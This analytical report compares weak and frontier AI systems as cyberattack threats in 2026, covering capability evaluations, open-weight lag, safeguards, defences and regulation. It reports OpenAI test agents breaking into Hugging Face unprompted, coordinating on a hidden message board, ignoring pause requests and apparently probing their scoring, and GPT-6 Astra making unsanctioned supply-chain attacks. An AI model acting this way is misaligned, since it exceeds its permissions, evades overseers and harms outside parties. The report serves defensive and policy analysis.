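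Slow recovery therefore matters as much as the number of attacks. A weak AI could increase the number, but it has few ways to make recovery slower. It would have to erase the backups that let staff restore their systems, or destroy equipment that is hard to replace, such as the largest electrical transformers, which can take more than a year to arrive. The one exception is if thousands of plants needed the same few specialists or spare parts, because each would wait longer even if the damage to any one plant was minor.

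A failure at a widely used software supplier could cause outages at many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Most of the machines were working again within about ten days. To cause a similar outage deliberately, an attacker would first have to break into such a supplier. The attackers behind NotPetya did this, but they were highly capable.

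Shared mistakes can have a similar effect even when the targets don't share a software supplier. The fault that let the attackers in the Polish case move through the private mobile network was common in Poland, and CERT Polska believes that similar set-ups are widespread abroad. Energy companies also often reuse passwords at many sites. An AI that learned to exploit one such mistake might get into hundreds of places, but it would have to stay hidden in all of them until it was ready to strike everywhere at once, and small models have shown no particular ability to avoid detection.

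One outage can make another last longer. Without electricity, water pumps and mobile networks eventually stop, and repairs become harder. Backup generators and help from unaffected regions limit this, but both become less useful as the affected area grows. Nobody has shown that attacks a weak AI could carry out would cause failures faster than people could repair them.

### How far up the scale?

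The evidence for each level of harm depends on whether the attacker is a weak AI or a person using basic methods. In the table, a weak-AI attack is one in which the AI does most of the hacking, even if a person chooses the targets.

| Level of harm | People using basic methods | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's loss | Shown many times | Shown, mainly with experienced people in charge |
| Disruption of a sector | Shown, as at Change Healthcare | Plausible |
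| Deaths | Plausible; ransomware contributed to a death in London, but the way in is unclear | Plausible |
| National failure of essential services | Not shown by these cases | Conjecture |
| Civilisational catastrophe | Conjecture | Conjecture |

If a weak AI contributes to someone's death, the cause will more likely be ransomware at a hospital or one of its suppliers than a sabotaged machine. The AI would need no medical knowledge and would not even have to identify its victim as a hospital.

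## What can the strongest systems do that weaker ones cannot?

The clearest difference testers have measured between the strongest AI systems and the rest is in long attacks. A weak AI might guess a password at a hospital's supplier, but the attackers at Change Healthcare still had nine days of work to do after they got in.

### An attack of 32 steps

AISI measures how far a model can get without human help on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

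Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. A newer version did twice as well, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the older version, with three completions in ten attempts. The difference between the two versions helps explain why people disagreed about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that some had seen results only for the older version.

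In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines the earlier results with those in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Average steps reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
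| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, older version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between one completion and three could easily be due to chance, though the difference between one and seven probably isn't.

Nobody was monitoring the network, no security software interfered, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI had also made sure there was a route to the database. These results therefore show that the best models can attack a small, poorly defended company once they have access to its network, but not how they would fare against active defenders.

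By late November 2026, AISI had listed no post about how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, performs on this network, or how any model performs on a defended one. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten other long scenarios, with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. These scores can't be compared directly with AISI's because the scenarios differ, but the increase suggests that the strongest models are still getting better at long attacks.

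### Why small differences in reliability matter

Unreliability does much more damage over 32 steps than over the five stages of the earlier example. If every step again succeeds independently, with probability *p*, then:

*chance of completing 32 steps = p³²*

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The formula can also be used to calculate reliability per step from the completion rate. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which corresponds to about 93% reliability per step. Seven completions in ten correspond to about 99%. A difference of six percentage points per step is therefore enough to explain a sevenfold difference in completed attacks.

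The later steps in the simulated attack are harder. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3's results fit this. A model that was 93% reliable at every step would complete 12 steps on average before its first failure, but Kimi K3 averaged 17, so it must have been more reliable than 93% on the early steps and less reliable on the later ones.

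Some failures also look more like a limit on what the model can do than bad luck. AISI reported that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost control of a long plan. Running the model again won't help much if it lacks the skill for step 12.

A strong model's advantage may come partly from recovering after mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, but notices when it fails and can retry once with the same independent chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing all the steps rises from 3% to 72%. A model that fails to notice its mistakes, as the one in the Toronto worm often did, gets none of this benefit.

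If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and removing an intruder at each step of a 32-step attack, even an attacker that never makes a mistake will finish only 19% of the time. The scores from AISI's undefended network therefore probably overstate what the same models could do in a company that monitors its systems, especially in long attacks.

### Attacking well-tested software

The strongest models can also build exploits for software that is very hard to attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit for it. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable models reached the most serious outcome, running code of their own choice, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

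Kimi K3 still scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, because the test gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. An attacker who wants to take over a computer cannot do much with a crash. These results are good evidence that the gap in building exploits is real, and unlike Anthropic's figures for Firefox, they come from two governments' testers.

Strong and weak models differ less clearly in their ability to find flaws. As the dispute over Mythos showed, a cheap model in a well-designed harness can find some zero-days in important software. The strongest models can find more of them and are better at turning them into working attacks. Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

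Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database program, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the protection that isolates websites from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw.

Irregular's difficulty ratings are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI, since Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Irregular compared two strong models, so its results show how quickly the strongest models are improving. A small model would presumably be much further behind.

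Even the strongest models need people to check their work. Palo Alto Networks used Mythos and two other advanced models to look for flaws in its own products, and about 30% of the reported flaws were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell after the company adapted the models to the systems they were searching. XBOW, another security company, found that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

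### Hundreds of agents working together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

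OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared service, and the notes grew into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

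The agents divided up the work without human instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some looked for flaws, some looked for passwords, and others concentrated on coordination. During its active periods, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

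The agents got into Hugging Face by combining accidentally published login details with previously unknown flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

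The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's tests. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

This attack harmed one firm. It took far more skill than the theft at Change Healthcare but did far less damage, because the agents were not trying to cause any. A criminal with the same access could have wiped the servers or tampered with code that other companies rely on.

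It is unclear whether weaker agents could do the same. Sharing discoveries should help them, because following a method is easier than inventing one. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced an exploit that another agent had worked out, although Hugging Face's systems then blocked their attempts to get wider access. But Sol is a strong model, and neither investigation tested small ones. The BOSSAI operator, who used weaker local models, had to coordinate his 12 agents himself.

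OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, but the group was inefficient. According to OpenAI, agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. The agents that used the most computing were the most likely to find and use the message board. Most criminals could not afford to run agents on this scale with models of the same quality unless somebody else paid for the computing.

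The independent investigation had limits. It covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI had set, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on events from 7 July onwards. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long records to study. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

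AISI has since found related behaviour in another strong model. In simulations it reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, the route NotPetya took, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Do the strongest systems defeat hardened targets?

OpenAI describes the systems its agents broke into at Hugging Face as "hardened production environments". That description is only partly convincing. A properly hardened network should stop an intruder on one machine from quickly gaining control of many others, and Hugging Face's did not. OpenAI also has a reason to describe the systems this way, because it looks less careless if its agents defeated strong defences. But Hugging Face was clearly not a neglected target, since the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get in. It also discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four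 days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

The incident is better evidence of persistence. Earlier that summer, agents had used flaws in OpenAI's own systems to communicate and get online. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet. The FortiGate attacker usually moved on when a target had installed its patches, but patches are much less likely to deter an attacker that can find new flaws.

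Persistence has not been enough to beat the best defences. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the challenges in Irregular's top category, and Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra was much better than Sol at almost everything except avoiding detection, where their success rates were 52% and 51%. If this pattern continues, monitoring may keep working against strong models for longer than patching does.

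### How long does the lead last?

An ability that only frontier models have today may be available to anyone within a year. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay by testing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looking for older frontier models that performed about as well.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, which put it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI had measured delays of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

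The delay was longer on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI's upper figure of seven months comes from this result. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best hacking models, so V4-Pro's delay in long attacks was more than seven months. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

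A more recent figure comes from Kimi K3, which in July got about as far through the network as Opus 4.6 had, a delay of five months. It also completed the whole attack once, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it remained well behind Mythos on average. It built no complete exploits on ExploitBench, which suggests a longer delay in exploit building. Lawfare describes a similar pattern in an independent test of an earlier Kimi model, which was competitive on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws.

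AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that arrived with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their matching a model from February can't be used to predict how long they will take to match one from April. AISI also did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a half to a third as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same delay could handle tasks only 40% to 20% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend, but AISI could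 not tell whether progress had permanently accelerated. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so its measurements are least certain for the longest tasks.

If the delay of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Newer models will probably have surpassed Astra by then, so an attacker using the open-weight equivalent would have an AI that is weak compared with the frontier but can still find some zero-days in widely used software. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those its agents showed at Hugging Face. OpenAI competes with the makers of open-weight models and may benefit from concern about them, but AISI's measurements make its prediction plausible.

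Abilities also become cheaper as they spread. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker might pay more or less. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price saves money only on attacks it can finish, and it did not get far through the network in The Last Ones.

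Safeguards make the delay shorter in practice than in tests. Testers usually turn off the safeguards on American frontier models to see what the models can do, but a criminal using the public version has to get around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by asking again. For a criminal without special access, the best open-weight model may already be more useful than a stronger model that usually refuses.

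The delay is probably longer for the small models that a worm could carry, since the leading open-weight models need far more than one GPU. AISI has not published an estimate for single-GPU models, but the self-replication experiments suggest that these models are also improving quickly.

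## Which threat is greater, and do the same defences answer both?

Open-weight models keep catching up with the frontier, so any comparison of weak and strong AI soon goes out of date. The table describes late 2026. "Weak AI" here means single-GPU models and the cheaper open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Anyone who can download it | The public, with most hacking help blocked; approved organisations, with fewer restrictions |
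| Price | From $0.11 per million tokens | For Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written |
| Safeguards its supplier can apply | Refusals, which users can remove | Refusals, monitoring and bans, which the supplier can update |
| Targets within reach | Machines with default passwords or old flaws | Also well-maintained software and unmonitored networks |
| Worst plausible harm | Disruption of a sector, or deaths | National disruption |
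| How soon | Already happening to single firms | Possible now in tests; for criminals, once safeguards fail or open-weight models catch up |

Mythos costs about 230 times as much as gpt-oss-20b for each token it reads. The prices come from Fort's tests of gpt-oss-20b and from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos.

The estimates of harm are the most speculative part of the table. Strong AI gets the higher rating mainly because it might be able to build an elite exploit like the one that spread WannaCry across so many unrelated networks. Nobody has reported an AI-built exploit spreading that way.

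Some open-weight models no longer fit neatly into either category. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the website, but this is an advance on Kimi K3, which a month earlier had failed to build a single complete exploit for Chrome.

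### The case for worrying about ordinary models

Much of the AI-assisted crime recorded in 2026 needed neither a frontier model nor an unknown flaw. In a November alert, the FBI reported that attackers mostly connected ARTEX, the free attack harness, to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), they preferred Flash because it was cheap and capable enough, and it produced no visible objections when they described an attack as a security test. The FBI said ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once.

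ARTEX users stole personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, they compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 other accounts. When many firms depend on the same service, a mediocre attacker could harm far more than one of them. However, ARTEX also works with frontier models, so a weak AI may not have carried out either attack.

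In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. British figures are broadly consistent with this. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began through a public-facing application, a remote-access service, phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The figure does not separate known flaws from zero-days, so some of these attacks may have required considerable skill.

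Schneier concludes that restrictions at a few large companies cannot contain the danger for long. Fort focuses more on defence. He thinks cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model searching only where flaws seem likely, and he worries that the publicity around Mythos could discourage organisations from using tools they can already get. His company sells such a tool, and the false alarms in its own tests show that much work remains after the search.

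The main weakness of the case for worrying about ordinary models is that attackers tend to use the cheapest tool that works. The popularity of DeepSeek Flash shows that many targets are easy, but it is little evidence of what the same people would do to well-defended organisations with a model that could find new flaws on demand.

### The case that frontier models are different in kind

Anthropic restricted Mythos on the grounds that many flaws survive for years because few people have the expertise to find and exploit them. Mythos made that expertise much easier to obtain. For example, it combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary account. Anthropic expected other models to gain similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to prepare before then, so it gave Mythos to 11 partners and more than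 40 other organisations that maintain important software, along with up to $100 million of free use. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the programme, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level describes the difference more precisely. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help;
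- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level after tests in which it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

An organisation that installs every patch and requires multifactor authentication is fairly safe from a weak attacker, but not from a model that can keep finding zero-days. This is the best reason to consider the strongest models a different kind of threat rather than a faster version of the same one.

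Newer evidence strengthens this argument. AISI had made sure its earlier simulated networks contained a route to the target. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

However, Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened" in their tests. Even a very well-built browser has no security team watching for intruders.

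Lambert, an AI researcher, gives the strongest reply to the warnings about Mythos. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. A few months later, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. On this argument, an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

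"Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in PHP and GitLab, came soon after Lambert published this argument. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead.

One month without a disaster is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but weak evidence about the following year, since criminals need time to build tools around a new model and victims may take months to discover a theft. Black October is also ambiguous, because when a flaw becomes public after a defender finds it, fewer attackers can use it in secret, at least once people install the patch.

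### Could defenders gain more than attackers?

A software maker can run a strong model on its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Mozilla fixed as many security flaws in Firefox in 30 days as it normally would in about 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An attacker who found the same flaws a month later could not have used them against an updated browser. Anthropic hopes that work like this will give defenders a "durable advantage".

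That advantage depends on who gets access first. CryptoSlate argues that if attackers had searched Firefox with a model like Mythos before Mozilla did, they could have collected enough flaws to combine into complete attacks before anyone repaired them. Restricting Mythos helped Mozilla, but restrictions can leave defenders without the tools they need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, says Hugging Face did this because it could not get access to a sufficiently capable frontier model.

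A commenter on Schneier's essay points out that a software maker can spread the cost of a six-month AI review over all its customers, while a company that only uses the software has to pay for its own AI defences and react within hours or days once an attack method becomes public.

Repairs can also help attackers. Working out an exploit from a patch, as the system that Google found did, is easier than looking for a zero-day because the model has much less code to read, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. A simple formula shows what this does to a slow organisation:

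*days exposed = days until the owner installs the patch − days until an exploit exists*

Suppose a criminal used to need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit. An owner who takes 43 days to install the patch, the latest median in Verizon's data, is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the criminal's time to one day, the same owner is exposed for 42 days. Even if the owner then halves the delay to about 21 days, the exposure is about 20 days, still longer than before. An owner whose software updates itself overnight is hardly exposed in either case.

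AI could therefore help defenders more than attackers on Firefox, which updates itself for most users, but help attackers more at a water utility that has to schedule every update months in advance. It will probably widen the security gap between well-maintained and neglected systems, and the neglected ones are those that a weak AI can attack.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and says that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies also say that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

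They give organisations five tasks:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer get support.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Practise responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They say these actions are "not new, but are now urgent", and that defenders should also use AI to find flaws and watch for unusual behaviour.

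The agencies do not say whether weak or strong AI is the greater threat. Their warning is mostly about frontier models, but the basic measures they recommend are useful against weak and strong AI alike, and most of their advice would have worked against Mirai and WannaCry. They also say that some breaches will happen anyway.

CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement cites no classified evidence. It also takes the agencies to expect that frontier models' abilities will become widely available within the year. This goes further than the statement, which says only that the transformation will come within months.

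### Which defences stop which attackers?

| Defence | Against a weak AI | Against a strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches | Stops attacks on known flaws | Slows it, since it can look for new ones |
| Multifactor authentication | Stops guessed passwords and most stolen ones | Closes one route among several |
| Fewer exposed services | Stops attacks that begin with a scan | Removes many routes, but not those through staff or suppliers |
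| Network separation | Often confines it to the first few machines | Slows it |
| Monitoring | Catches noisy agents if somebody reacts in time | May be the best chance of stopping it |
| Offline backups | Limit destruction, but not theft | Limit destruction, but not theft |
| AI-assisted repair | Removes easy flaws if owners install the repair | Leaves it fewer flaws to find |

The best evidence for patching and strong authentication comes from the FortiGate campaign, in which the attackers broke into only devices without multifactor authentication and usually stopped when they reached patched networks. OpenAI's agents were far more persistent. Records of individual attacks like these do not show what share of break-ins patching or strong authentication prevents.

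Multifactor authentication also fails if an attacker can persuade a person to help. Amazon observed ARTEX users attacking cryptocurrency exchanges by imitating a person's face or voice with live deepfakes to get past identity checks.

Taking a service off the internet is the simplest way to stop a weak attacker, because a scanner can no longer find it. In one of the Unit 42 cases, a login requirement defeated both of a DeepSeek model's independent attacks. The NCSC recommends securing internet-facing systems first and then working inwards, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. After the AISI result in December, it similarly advised reducing exposure and installing patches within hours. An attacker can still get around this defence by tricking an employee or breaking into a supplier.

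Network separation did not stop Mythos in AISI's 32-step simulation. But nobody was defending that network, and separation works best when it gives defenders time to react. A small worm would also spread much less easily in a divided network than in the flat one in Toronto.

Monitoring is more likely to catch a long attack than a short one. If each step carries a 5% chance of detection, an intruder that never makes a mistake finishes 77% of five-step attacks but only 19% of 32-step ones. Monitoring is therefore most likely to miss the quick, crude attacks that suit a weak AI, so it is better to block these before they get into the system. A strong AI that gets in may still have dozens of steps to complete, and monitoring could detect it at any of them.

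Current attack harnesses are fairly easy to spot, but Google's researchers expect that to change as the tools improve, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Some ARTEX users have already gained high-level access in under three hours, while a typical organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder. At that pace, monitoring is of little use unless software can disconnect a suspicious machine without waiting for a person.

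Backups work equally well against unskilled and skilled attackers, as long as the attacker cannot reach them. The Polish heating plant reloaded its controllers from backups and recovered quickly. However, the FortiGate attacker targeted backup servers, and the ConnectWise case shows that a connected backup service can help an attacker reach more victims. An offline copy avoids both problems.

Paul Chichester of the NCSC said "We can't patch everything" in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. He thinks practising for incidents is the most useful thing an organisation can do. A hospital with an old scanner that nobody can update might, for example, check that staff can deliver blood test results on paper. This wouldn't prevent an attack, but it could save a patient's life whichever kind of AI the attacker used.

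### Why safeguards do not follow a downloaded model

OpenAI controls the computers that Astra runs on, so it can add separate programs that check each conversation for signs of an attack, and can apply stricter rules to suspicious accounts. OpenAI was willing to release Astra widely on 3 September, two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level, because of these safeguards. Such safeguards sometimes fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general methods for getting past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix such a weakness for every user.

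A downloaded model comes without those programs, and a criminal has no reason to add them. Its only safeguards are its trained refusals, which users can remove, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes. Users often don't need to remove them. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

The developer cannot recall a downloaded model either, and the same is true of harnesses. ARTEX's creator withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, and researchers counted more than 1,600 control pages for it on the open internet in early November.

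Developers can still act before they release an open-weight model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of new models, while Alibaba kept the parameters of its latest flagship model private. Z.ai used its two-week delay partly to warn organisations about flaws in their systems.

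Schneier doubts that a developer can remove a model's ability to attack without also removing its ability to defend, because both need the same knowledge. But the new Chinese models reportedly got better at defence and worse at attack. If independent testers confirm this, Schneier's claim is too strong. Even then, criminals could keep using the older models they have already downloaded.

### Do the rules cover weak models?

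Company safety frameworks mostly apply to strong models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, which a model that can only break into neglected servers cannot do.

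OpenAI followed this framework when it released gpt-oss-20b, which it judged to be below High, and ESET later found the model in prototype ransomware. The framework was not designed to prevent this kind of misuse, and ESET's finding does not mean that OpenAI broke its own rules or that the model caused any damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the highest levels of ability.

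The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model clearly behind the frontier falls outside these duties almost by definition.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation is:

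*training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A single-GPU model with 27 billion parameters would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, assuming 30 trillion training tokens, which is roughly half the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold and can consider its number of users when doing so, so a weak but very popular model might qualify. Without that designation, the Act exempts the developers of many open models even from some documentation duties.

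Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because the small models that can guess passwords are much like the ones people use to write emails. Rules about the targets can do more. Since 2024, Britain has banned makers of most consumer devices from shipping them with a common default password. That law applies to a camera whether the attack comes from a fixed program like Mirai, a small model or Astra.
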